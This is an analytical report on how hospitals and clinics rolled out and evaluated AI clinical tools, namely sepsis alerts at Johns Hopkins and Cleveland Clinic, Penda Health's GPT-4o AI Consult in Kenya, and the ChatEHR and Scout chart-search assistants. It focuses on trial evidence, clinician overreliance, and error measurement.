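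Only 11.7% of the 1,895 flags were correct. This figure can't be compared directly with the 38% from Johns Hopkins, because one patient could trigger several flags and a flag more than 24 hours from onset counted as false. The product flagged 185 visits with sepsis in time and 784 visits without sepsis. Most flags were false partly because only about 3% of the visits involved sepsis. According to the summary, clinicians should not decide that a patient has sepsis based on a flag alone, so the product's safety depends on the clinician's check.

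### Whether prompt confirmation saved lives

A 2022 study by Roy Adams and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* covered 6,877 patients with sepsis. It compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert, according to Healthcare Dive, no clinician confirmed in that time. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports that, after adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply that about 14% of patients died with prompt confirmation and 18% without it. Henry, Adams and colleagues also found that prompt confirmation was associated with a first antibiotic order 1.85 hours earlier.

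Bayesian Health says that patients with sepsis are 18% less likely to die when clinicians act on its alerts in time. That difference may not be due only to the timely response, because clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and the reasons for their decisions may also have affected who survived. They were more likely to dismiss alerts on patients who lacked key symptoms or were more severely ill, and alerts that came in the evening or at night. A very ill patient on an understaffed night shift might have a higher risk of death however clinicians handled the alert. The researchers could adjust for recorded differences such as severity scores, but not for everything a clinician noticed at the bedside. The comparison could also understate the benefit of a timely response if clinicians confirmed alerts fastest when patients were obviously in danger.

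Even without confounding, the comparison could not measure overreliance. It includes only patients who had sepsis, so every alert in it was correct. It excludes patients who received unnecessary antibiotics because of a false alert.

Johns Hopkins introduced the alert at its hospitals on different dates over 13 months. If it had also randomized the order of the hospitals, as in a stepped-wedge trial, it would have compared hospitals with and without the alert, so clinicians' choices could not have determined which group a patient was in.

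The background runs would have made such a trial even more useful, because researchers could have compared patients without sepsis whose alerts were shown to clinicians with those whose alerts were hidden. The difference in antibiotic use between the two groups would estimate how much unnecessary treatment the alert caused. With only five hospitals, though, the estimate would be imprecise, and chance could have put both academic hospitals last in the order.

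Researchers in Thailand ran a randomized trial of a different sepsis alert at a single centre. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reports that 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when clinicians had the alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. Because the trial was randomized, it is better evidence that an alert speeds up treatment, but these figures also leave out patients without sepsis.

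### Cleveland Clinic's expansion

Cleveland Clinic tried Bayesian Health's tool at two hospitals before expanding it. One was Fairview Hospital, where the tool covered more than 3,330 patients in 2024 and early 2025, according to a September 2025 press release (Cleveland Clinic, 2025). By the time of the release, thirteen of its hospitals had the tool, and Cleveland Clinic planned to extend it across its hospitals in Ohio and Florida that year.

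According to the release, the system at Fairview reduced false alerts tenfold compared with older alerts based on fixed criteria, identified 46% more cases, and flagged seven times as many cases before the patient received antibiotics. These are the clinic's own figures, from what it calls a "pre-clinical alert comparison", and the clinic has invested in Bayesian Health. The size of the investment is undisclosed, according to Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor* (2026).

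All three results describe the alerts and leave out how clinicians responded to them. Suppose the old system produced 1,000 false alerts and 50 correct ones. With the improvements reported at Fairview, the new system would produce 100 false alerts and 73 correct ones, and the share of false alerts would fall from 95% to 58%. Clinicians would then have less reason to doubt an alert, so before widening access, a hospital should check how many of the remaining false alerts clinicians confirm, a figure the release does not give.

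MemorialCare, a Californian health system, has been more open about why it is expanding the same tool. In MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026), James Leo, the chief medical officer of MemorialCare's physician society, says 90% adoption in the emergency department makes him confident in a system-wide rollout. Leo also reports that mortality is 3.6 percentage points lower when clinicians engage with the flag, but this comparison may be confounded in the same way as the one at Johns Hopkins. High adoption shows that staff are not ignoring the tool. However, if high adoption becomes a condition for the next stage, a site where clinicians confirm every alert would easily meet it.

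Hospitals now also have a financial reason to expand use of the tool. In September 2026, Bayesian Health announced that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, had approved an add-on payment for it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Many hospitals installed a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of EHR software, before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly. An independent validation covering 38,455 hospitalizations then found that it caught only 33% of sepsis cases. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) gives its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that were correct, as 12%. Clinicians who were reassured by the absence of an alert risked an omission error in the two thirds of sepsis cases that the model missed. The false alarms also discouraged staff from responding to alerts. According to *When the algorithm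 passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

According to the same article, the model had partly learned to detect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, a fault that a simple accuracy test would miss. It reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when it used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when it used data from before they ordered a blood culture. A physician who already suspects sepsis may therefore take the alert as independent confirmation when it largely reflects their own suspicion. TREWS excluded antibiotics from its input data, which removes one sign of that suspicion, but the product that the FDA cleared uses data on medications and requests for specialist advice, so the problem could arise there too.

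A hospital could have found the low sensitivity by running the model on its own past records, as the Johns Hopkins team did with TREWS to set each threshold. The published results are several years old and may not apply to the versions of Epic's model in use today. Regulation has also changed. MedCity News reports that many sepsis tools reached hospitals without FDA review, and that Bayesian Health's was the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance. The FDA study covered only four hospitals, so others still need to test the tool on their own patients.

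### What a site-by-site rollout can catch

A site-by-site rollout is good at finding problems that appear quickly and differ between hospitals, such as a high local error rate or too many alerts on one ward. The first users can also show where the tool doesn't fit their work. At the hospital in the interview study, whose dates match Howard County's, only the emergency department had TREWS from November 2017 to March 2018, while the team refined the model and the workflow. The previous alert there had prompted one physician to reorder a blood test every time they opened a chart, even after they had ruled out sepsis. Developers can fix a fault like that at one hospital before the tool reaches the next four.

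Rare errors are much harder to catch. If a fault in an alert seriously harmed one patient in 5,000, a pilot with 3,330 patients, the number at Fairview, would have about a 51% chance of including no such case. If thirteen hospitals then each used the tool on as many patients, about nine people would be harmed. Even if a case did occur during the pilot, someone would still have to connect the injury with the alert.

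A pilot can also end before clinicians become dependent on the tool. At Howard County, the emergency department stage lasted only about four months, and the deployment team attended staff meetings and answered questions. Clinicians may check the tool's output more carefully under those conditions than they do a year later. Several people interviewed by Henry, Kornfield and colleagues worried about dependence, and one expected that many people "will quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do".

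Henry, Adams and colleagues found that clinicians who had recently dealt with an alert were less likely to dismiss one for a patient who did have sepsis. This familiarity might also make them more likely to confirm a false alert, but the analysis didn't test that.

Staggered starting dates can help show whether clinicians confirm more false alerts the longer they use the system. In May 2019, Howard County had used TREWS in all units for more than a year, while Sibley was just starting. If each hospital tracked the share of false alerts that clinicians confirmed, a rise linked to length of use would appear first at Howard County and then at the other hospitals after a similar number of months, whereas a rise caused by a bad flu season would appear everywhere at once. The health system would have to keep measuring after the last hospital had joined. The FDA summary's outline of Bayesian Health's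 monitoring plan includes tracking how often alerts are right, but doesn't mention tracking how often clinicians accept wrong ones.

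## AI Consult at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

AI Consult comments on nearly every decision in a primary care visit, whereas a sepsis alert covers one condition. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool for its clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. They often see patients with no senior colleague to consult.

### What happens during a visit

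Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that Penda introduced in January 2025:

1. The clinician fills in the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications in the EHR, then moves to another field.
2. The EHR sends GPT-4o the notes so far, without the patient's identity. The prompt also contains summaries of clinical guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics, and examples of what deserves each colour.
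3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician keeps the decision or changes it. After a change, the tool runs again and returns a new colour.

Penda first considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back. Checking too early led to repeated red alerts in testing, because acknowledging one alert set off a check of notes that the clinician was still writing, which produced another.

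Penda kept red alerts for missing vital signs but relaxed the rule for missing details of the patient's history, because the early version interrupted clinicians too often.

Some alerts prompt the clinician to examine the patient again. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart because it was beating fast. Njeri heard a murmur through the stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

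Other alerts come closer to supplying the answer. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood count also showed anaemia. The tool pointed out the anaemia and suggested investigating causes such as iron deficiency. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses, but the final record lists no iron tests. The patient's red cells were small, as they usually are in iron deficiency, so the diagnosis may well have been right, but the clinician had apparently not confirmed the cause.

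### From a button to an automatic check

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases, scoring each output from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 outputs a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and the last case had too few notes to judge. Finding no harmful outputs among 99 is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a true rate of about 3%.

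*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review, in which trained physicians assessed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 where clinicians had used the button. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), including 37 that raised major concerns. Penda's audit found none in 99 cases, a result with a chance of about 1 in 3,000 if the same rate had applied. The two groups of reviewers therefore probably used different standards, though the larger review also covered only the longest of the tool's four types of feedback. A clinic that audits its own tool could ask outside physicians to score some of the same cases.

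Clinicians' ratings would not have revealed the problem. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report that clinicians rated 31% of the tool's responses and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up.

Use of the button rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Some clinicians told Obong’o and colleagues that they used it only for complex or unclear cases. A clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask for help, so the researchers recommended finding alternatives to a tool that runs only on request. For this reason, the January 2025 version runs automatically. It can catch mistakes that clinicians don't suspect, but it may also give wrong advice on more of their correct decisions.

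### Shadow mode for half of the clinicians

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda randomly gave the new version to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The analysis covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. Because both groups worked in the same clinics over the same weeks, differences between neighbourhoods or seasons could not easily explain the results.

For clinicians without access, the tool ran in shadow mode, producing alerts they did not see. Hospitals usually use this mode before a tool goes live, but Penda ran it alongside live use, so it could compare what happened to the same kinds of alert with and without clinicians seeing them. This comparison matters because clinicians add to their notes during a visit, and some red alerts would disappear without any prompting.

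February was a trial period. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that the tool slowed down as more people used it. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. In response to clinicians' feedback, Penda also stopped alerts about missing information that its clinics don't routinely collect, such as children's blood pressure.

### The left-in-red rate

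Penda's main measure was the left-in-red rate, the share of visits in which the last AI check for at least one category was red. For example, a clinician might prescribe an antibiotic for a cold and receive a red alert. If the clinician removes the drug, the tool runs again and will probably return yellow or green. If the clinician acknowledges the alert but keeps the drug, the visit counts as left in red.

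At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda reviewed the alerts and judged most of them to be of high quality. It wanted to know whether clinicians weren't seeing the alerts, weren't reading them, or had decided not to act on them. During the trial period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups were not yet reliably visible.

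In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Experienced colleagues gave weekly coaching, and managers praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. Each clinician received their left-in-red rate and their decile among peers, which surprised many of them. Coaches also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been finishing them after the patient had collected the medicine, too late to act on an alert.

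The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those in shadow mode, so an easier mix of patients is unlikely to have caused the fall. However, the whole AI group received the coaching, rankings and technical repairs at around the same time, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red also fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but stayed at 45% to 50% in shadow mode. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them. Clinicians may also have learned what to include in a note to avoid a red result. Both probably happened to some extent, since clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes and also made fewer errors, as rated by physicians.

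### The 2025 quality study

Penda and OpenAI studied the rollout together. They report 39,849 visits in total, but the paper's counts for the two groups, 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the results for March and April. Its last two columns are calculated from the reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

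| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool (95% confidence interval) | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | about 28% | about 19% |
| Tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | about 35% | about 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | about 35% | about 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | about 57% | about 49% |

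In February, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% less common with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool also spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 for those without it. Visits with more checks accounted for most of the extra time, which suggests that clinicians spent it dealing with the tool's feedback.

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Pairs of physicians rated 1,387 of the visits, and Korom and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.22 to 0.29. In roughly four visits out of ten, the two physicians disagreed about whether there was a treatment error. Random disagreement affects both groups alike, so it would tend to make the tool look less effective than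 it was.

The notes may have biased the ratings in favour of the tool. The physicians rating the notes never saw the patients, and by the end of the study the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. As in the Nigerian study, fuller notes can make care look better than it was. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors rose from 13% to 21.5%. GPT-4.1 was similar to the LLM that had prompted the clinicians to revise their notes, and Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the larger reduction may be an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it.

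OpenAI makes GPT-4o, so it had an interest in the result. It funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, selected the physician raters, and advised Penda on developing the tool. Seventeen of the paper's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how far those interests could influence the results. The researchers released their analysis code but could not release the patient data.

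### The 2026 randomized trial

Researchers from the Kenya Medical Research Institute, the University of Birmingham, the non-profit organisation PATH and other institutions then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

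The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of treatment failure with the tool, but this interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

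The raw percentages slightly favour the group without the tool, but the adjusted result favours the group with it, so public accounts of the trial differ. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, while the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre gave the raw percentages.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. The table uses two imaginary clinics to show how such an imbalance can reverse a result.

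| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 44 of 1,100 (4.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 12 of 600 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics | 45 of 1,200 (3.8%) | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. This is Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis avoids the problem by comparing patients within clinics. It is the better guide here, but it can't make up for the small number of failures.

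The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A difference is hard to detect partly because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and gave clinicians with the tool higher ratings for diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), treatment plan (1.71) and completeness (1.68). But specific measures of treatment changed little. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Treatment of high blood pressure and referrals for malnutrition also did not differ clearly.

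Earlier use of the tool may have reduced the difference between the groups. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same network. Some clinicians in the group without the tool had probably used it that spring and kept the habits they had learned.

### How often clinicians followed unsafe advice

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The table combines these judgements, using counts from a diagram by Agweyu and colleagues.

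| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |

Clinicians at least partly followed unsafe advice in 25 of 42 cases (60%) and safe advice in 712 of 918 (78%), so they were somewhat selective. However, they fully followed unsafe advice about as often as safe advice (21% and 20%). With only 42 cases, the 60% figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 73%. It may also overstate overreliance, because a clinician who partly followed unsafe advice might have taken the sound part and left the rest.

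The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in 284 of the 1,000 cases: 180 of the 195 in which clinicians followed the advice fully, 86 of the 573 in which they followed it partly, and 18 of the 232 in which they didn't follow it. At least 634 of the 716 unjustified choices were failures to act fully on safe advice, so by this standard, underreliance on red alerts was far more common than overreliance.

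The panel's standard may have been harsh, because reading the AI's advice in order to rate it could have influenced the panel's view of what the clinician should have done. Reviewers could guard against this by writing their own plan for each patient before seeing the alert.

The older, on-request version seemed more worrying. In the safety review of 1,469 visits, clinicians adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%), 25 fully and 42 partly, but acted on beneficial advice only 22% of the time. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on beneficial guidance. A follow-up of the harmful cases found no injured patients.

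This difference could largely reflect clinicians' reluctance to revise their notes. They made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of visits. A later check of the harmful outputs rated as major concerns found that most had failed to correct a mistake, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who never changed anything would appear to adopt all such endorsements and ignore all helpful corrections. The difference therefore doesn't show that bad advice is more persuasive, although at least one clinician did prescribe an unsuitable antibiotic after following the tool.

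Red alerts in the newer version are a better test because each one flags something in the notes as a problem, so clinicians who follow it usually have to make a change. Penda could improve the test further by comparing, as the Madrid copilot study did, how often the final plan matched unsafe advice when clinicians had seen the advice and when shadow mode had hidden it.

### What a target for clearing red alerts rewards

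The left-in-red rate measures compliance with the tool, so it falls whether a clinician acts on a good alert or gives in to a bad one.

Suppose two clinicians each receive 1,000 red alerts in separate visits, of which 42 are unsafe, as in the panel's review. The first follows every alert and has a left-in-red rate of 0%, while the second follows all but the 42 unsafe ones and has a rate of 4.2%. The second clinician has better judgement but would rank worse against peers and appear to have room to improve.

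By the end of the 2025 study, the clinician at the 10th percentile left no visits in red, down from 20% at the start. If unsafe alerts were as common then as in the trial, a clinician with 100 red alerts would have received about four unsafe ones. To leave no visits in red, that clinician must have changed the plan or the notes each time, unless the tool returned a different colour when it ran again. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. The target gives a clinician in that position a reason to give up a sensible decision.

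Clinicians can also clear an alert without changing the patient's care. If the tool flags a plan for lacking advice about when to return, the clinician can add that advice to the plan without telling the patient, and the log would still show the problem as corrected.

Penda still had good reasons for its target. If coaching persuaded clinicians to follow, at least partly, every alert the panel reviewed, they would act on 206 more pieces of safe advice and 17 more pieces of unsafe advice, or about 12 to 1. Patients would benefit unless the average piece of unsafe advice did much more harm than the average piece of safe advice did good. Physician-rated errors fell after the coaching began, which is consistent with a net benefit.

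The calculation depends on the tool's error rate. If a faulty update made a fifth of red alerts unsafe and clinicians continued to clear them, the left-in-red rate would stay low and managers would see no sign of the problem. Penda could also track the share of unsafe red alerts that clinicians follow, though this takes a lot of reviewing, since 1,000 alerts contained only 42 unsafe ones. Penda could also let clinicians reject an alert with a short reason, and leave the visit out of their score if a reviewer agrees.

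It is unknown whether the coaching made clinicians accept more unsafe advice. The 1,000 alerts came from the trial, in which researchers added no incentives to follow the tool. Comparing unsafe alerts from February and April 2025 would be more informative, because the coaching began between those months.

### A green tick is not a confirmation

Red alerts can lead to commission errors, and green ticks can lead to omission errors if clinicians take them as proof that nothing is wrong. Korom and colleagues compared the tool's final colour in each category with the physicians' ratings. For clinicians in shadow mode, the comparison used the colour the tool would have shown.

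| Type of error | Visits with an error when the final colour was red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Treatment errors were half as common in green visits as in red ones, but physicians still found them in a third of green visits. For tests, the colour had no clear relationship with errors.

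Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, since the physicians often disagreed. Others are an expected result of the tool's design, because GPT-4o receives only what the clinician recorded and Penda kept thresholds lenient to prevent alert fatigue.

Penda added the tick because clinicians were waiting after each entry in case an alert was still coming. The tick shows that the check has finished, but clinicians may also read it as approval. Njeri told NPR that the tool was like a superior who says "you're doing okay". A grey symbol labelled "check finished" would also end the waiting, without suggesting that the plan is correct.

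Penda could use shadow mode to test whether the tick makes clinicians less careful. Among visits in which the first check of the treatment was green, it could compare the final error rates of clinicians who saw the tick and those who didn't. A higher rate among those who saw it would suggest false reassurance. A lower rate would be harder to interpret, because clinicians with the tool had also received other advice by that point in the visit.

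### Penda's patient safety reports

Any member of Penda's staff can file a patient safety report, and the quality team reviews every one. Staff filed 12 reports during the 2025 study, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about patients whose clinicians did not. The team found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

In three of the seven reports from the AI group, including the one about the infant who died, the tool gave a warning that might have prevented or reduced the harm. In three others, it failed to suggest a safer course. One of these patients received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, another had a positive test for a stomach infection that the clinician missed, and the third was a child wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer. The clinicians may have overlooked these problems anyway, or they may have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance.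 In the seventh case, the notes contained too little information for the tool to help.

Shadow mode also made the five other reports more useful, because the team could look up alerts that the clinicians had never seen. In three cases, a red alert might have prevented the mistake. One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The hidden alerts had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

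Physicians' ratings of the notes imply treatment errors in about half of all visits, or roughly 20,000 visits during the study, but there were only twelve reports. Most of these errors probably did no visible harm, so staff had little reason to report them. The absence of reports blaming the tool is therefore weak evidence that clinicians seldom accepted its mistakes.

Patients are unlikely to fill this gap. Among patients whose visits the physicians rated, 7.9% of those who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they feel they need. If the tool led a clinician to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic, the patient might still be satisfied with the visit.

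## Chart-search assistants at Stanford and Duke

A chart-search assistant reports what is in a patient's record, whereas AI Consult comments on a clinician's plan. To use a chart-search assistant, the clinician types a question about one patient, and an LLM searches the notes, test results and other documents and writes an answer. ChatEHR at Stanford Medicine and Scout at Duke Health both do this inside the EHR. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) states that Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment. According to *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026), ChatEHR's LLM has standing instructions to use only facts from the patient's notes.

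A wrong summary can still lead to a wrong treatment. Suppose the physician treating the woman with a bladder infection asks about her kidneys, and the assistant reports a normal result from two years ago but leaves out last week's. The physician could then prescribe nitrofurantoin even though no AI suggested it. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues checked a sample of Scout's statements by hand and found that outdated information was one of the two main errors.

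Users also ask these tools for judgements. One Scout user asked for a patient's correct ESI level, a score that rates how urgently an emergency patient needs care. Yeh and colleagues classify 14.7% of Scout's tasks as requests to evaluate or derive something, such as a risk, a disease stage or eligibility for a trial. For a clinician, accepting a wrong score is much the same mistake as accepting a wrong recommendation.

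Doctors can also miss useful information by ignoring a good answer. In one Stanford biopsy case, almost 70 stains of a lymph node had not produced a specific diagnosis. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from outside Stanford, which led the doctors to a definite one.

### How Stanford released ChatEHR

Stanford's team began developing ChatEHR in 2023, according to Stanford University (2025). In January 2025 it gave the chat window to 15 users, and by June about 150 people were testing it. The testers answered surveys and gave interviews, and the developers responded by adding features such as a choice of time range and data sources. In August the team presented the pilot's results to Stanford's executives, who approved a wider release. Shah and colleagues don't say what error rate would have led the executives to refuse.

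On September 9, 2025, Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants. New users watched a training video that explained the main features, gave tips on writing prompts and stressed that they must verify outputs before using them for decisions. Of 114 people who answered a survey about the video, 99 said it had prepared them to use the tool. In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training and used ChatEHR. By July 2026, it had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

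The video told users to verify, but at the time ChatEHR did not link its statements to their sources. To check a summary, users had to search the chart themselves, which is the work the tool is supposed to save them. Shah and colleagues planned to add citations linking to the exact place in the record.

### Checking summaries claim by claim

The Stanford team could not test ChatEHR on every question in advance, because users can ask anything. It concentrated on summaries, which made up about 30% of the answers after the release, and used software to compare them with the patient's record:

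1. The software cuts the summary and the record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters.
2. For each piece of the summary, it retrieves up to 200 pieces of the record that are closest in meaning.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an LLM from Google, judges whether the retrieved text supports every clinically relevant fact in that piece of the summary.
4. An LLM sorts the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

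A hallucination is a statement with no basis in the record, such as a procedure that nobody documented. An inaccuracy is a statement that contradicts the record, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5. The team ran the check on summaries from July 2025, before the wide release, and on a 10% sample of sessions from September 9 to December 1.

| | Before wide release | After wide release |
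|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| All unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The rate of unsupported claims fell by only 6%, and Shah and colleagues give no confidence interval for the change. The users and their patients had also changed, so it is unclear whether ChatEHR itself had improved. Because the rate changed so little, the pilot gave the executives a good estimate of the error rate to expect.

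Wider use multiplied the number of unsupported claims even though the rate per summary hardly changed. The 10% sample contained 719 summaries, so users probably received about 7,200 in those twelve weeks. At 2.33 unsupported claims each, those summaries would have contained nearly 17,000. The risk to patients depended on how many of these claims were real errors, how many mattered and how many the clinicians caught.

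The automated check probably exaggerates the first number. Gao and colleagues used a similar method on Scout, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and then reviewed every claim in the answers for five patients. The judge had accepted 170 of the 187 claims, and the reviewers agreed every time. It had rejected the other 17, but the record supported 11 of them. In some cases, the judge had missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly. Of the remaining six, two were true but lacked a proper citation.

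If only 6 in 17 of ChatEHR's flagged claims were also real errors, the average would fall from 2.33 to about 0.8 per summary. This is a rough guess, because it applies a result from five Duke patients to a different tool and a different judge. Stanford could get a measured figure by asking clinicians to review a few hundred flagged claims and some that the software had accepted.

Most of the errors that the Stanford team found by manual review involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values and vital signs, or who had done what. In others, ChatEHR got the overall plan wrong, for example by mistaking an investigation of the lungs for one of the heart. The software also instructed the LLM to rate the harm each summary could cause, from none to death, but Shah and colleagues don't report those ratings. On the same scale, no error in 70 Scout outputs was rated as capable of moderate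 harm or worse.

A larger gap in claim-by-claim checking is that it can't find what the summary leaves out. A summary that omitted last week's kidney result could pass with no unsupported claims. To detect omissions, a reviewer would have to decide what a good summary of that patient should contain and then look for it. In Scout's trial, physicians who knew the patients' charts scored completeness in roughly this way.

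### Scout's trial and release

Scout attaches a citation to each claim. Selecting a citation opens an evidence card, a panel that shows the passage or data point behind the claim. The card doesn't reveal omissions unless the user reads further.

Gao and colleagues tested Scout in a randomized trial with 20 clinicians and other staff from seven specialties. Each participant completed a realistic task, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion, for ten patients. They used Scout for five patients and the EHR alone for the other five. A senior physician scored the results for accuracy, completeness and relevance without knowing who had produced them or how.

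Participants averaged 6.0 minutes per case with Scout and 9.7 without it, a reduction of 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31.1% to 43.5%). Their work also scored 0.84 points higher for completeness with Scout, on a scale from 0 to 10. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61). The trial was designed to test only whether accuracy would fall by more than half a point with Scout, and the result rules that out.

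Participants rated their own performance slightly lower when they used Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of facts they have found themselves. If so, the doubt could give them a useful reason to check, but it could fade as they get used to the tool.

Duke widened access by groups of users, whereas Johns Hopkins had introduced its sepsis alert hospital by hospital.

| Stage | Dates | Who had access |
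|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | September to December 2025 | 20 participants |
| Limited launch, early users | September 22 to December 31, 2025 | 213 staff who had worked with the developers before |
| Limited launch, specialty groups | January to July 8, 2026 | 110 more users from specialty groups, then others by word of mouth |
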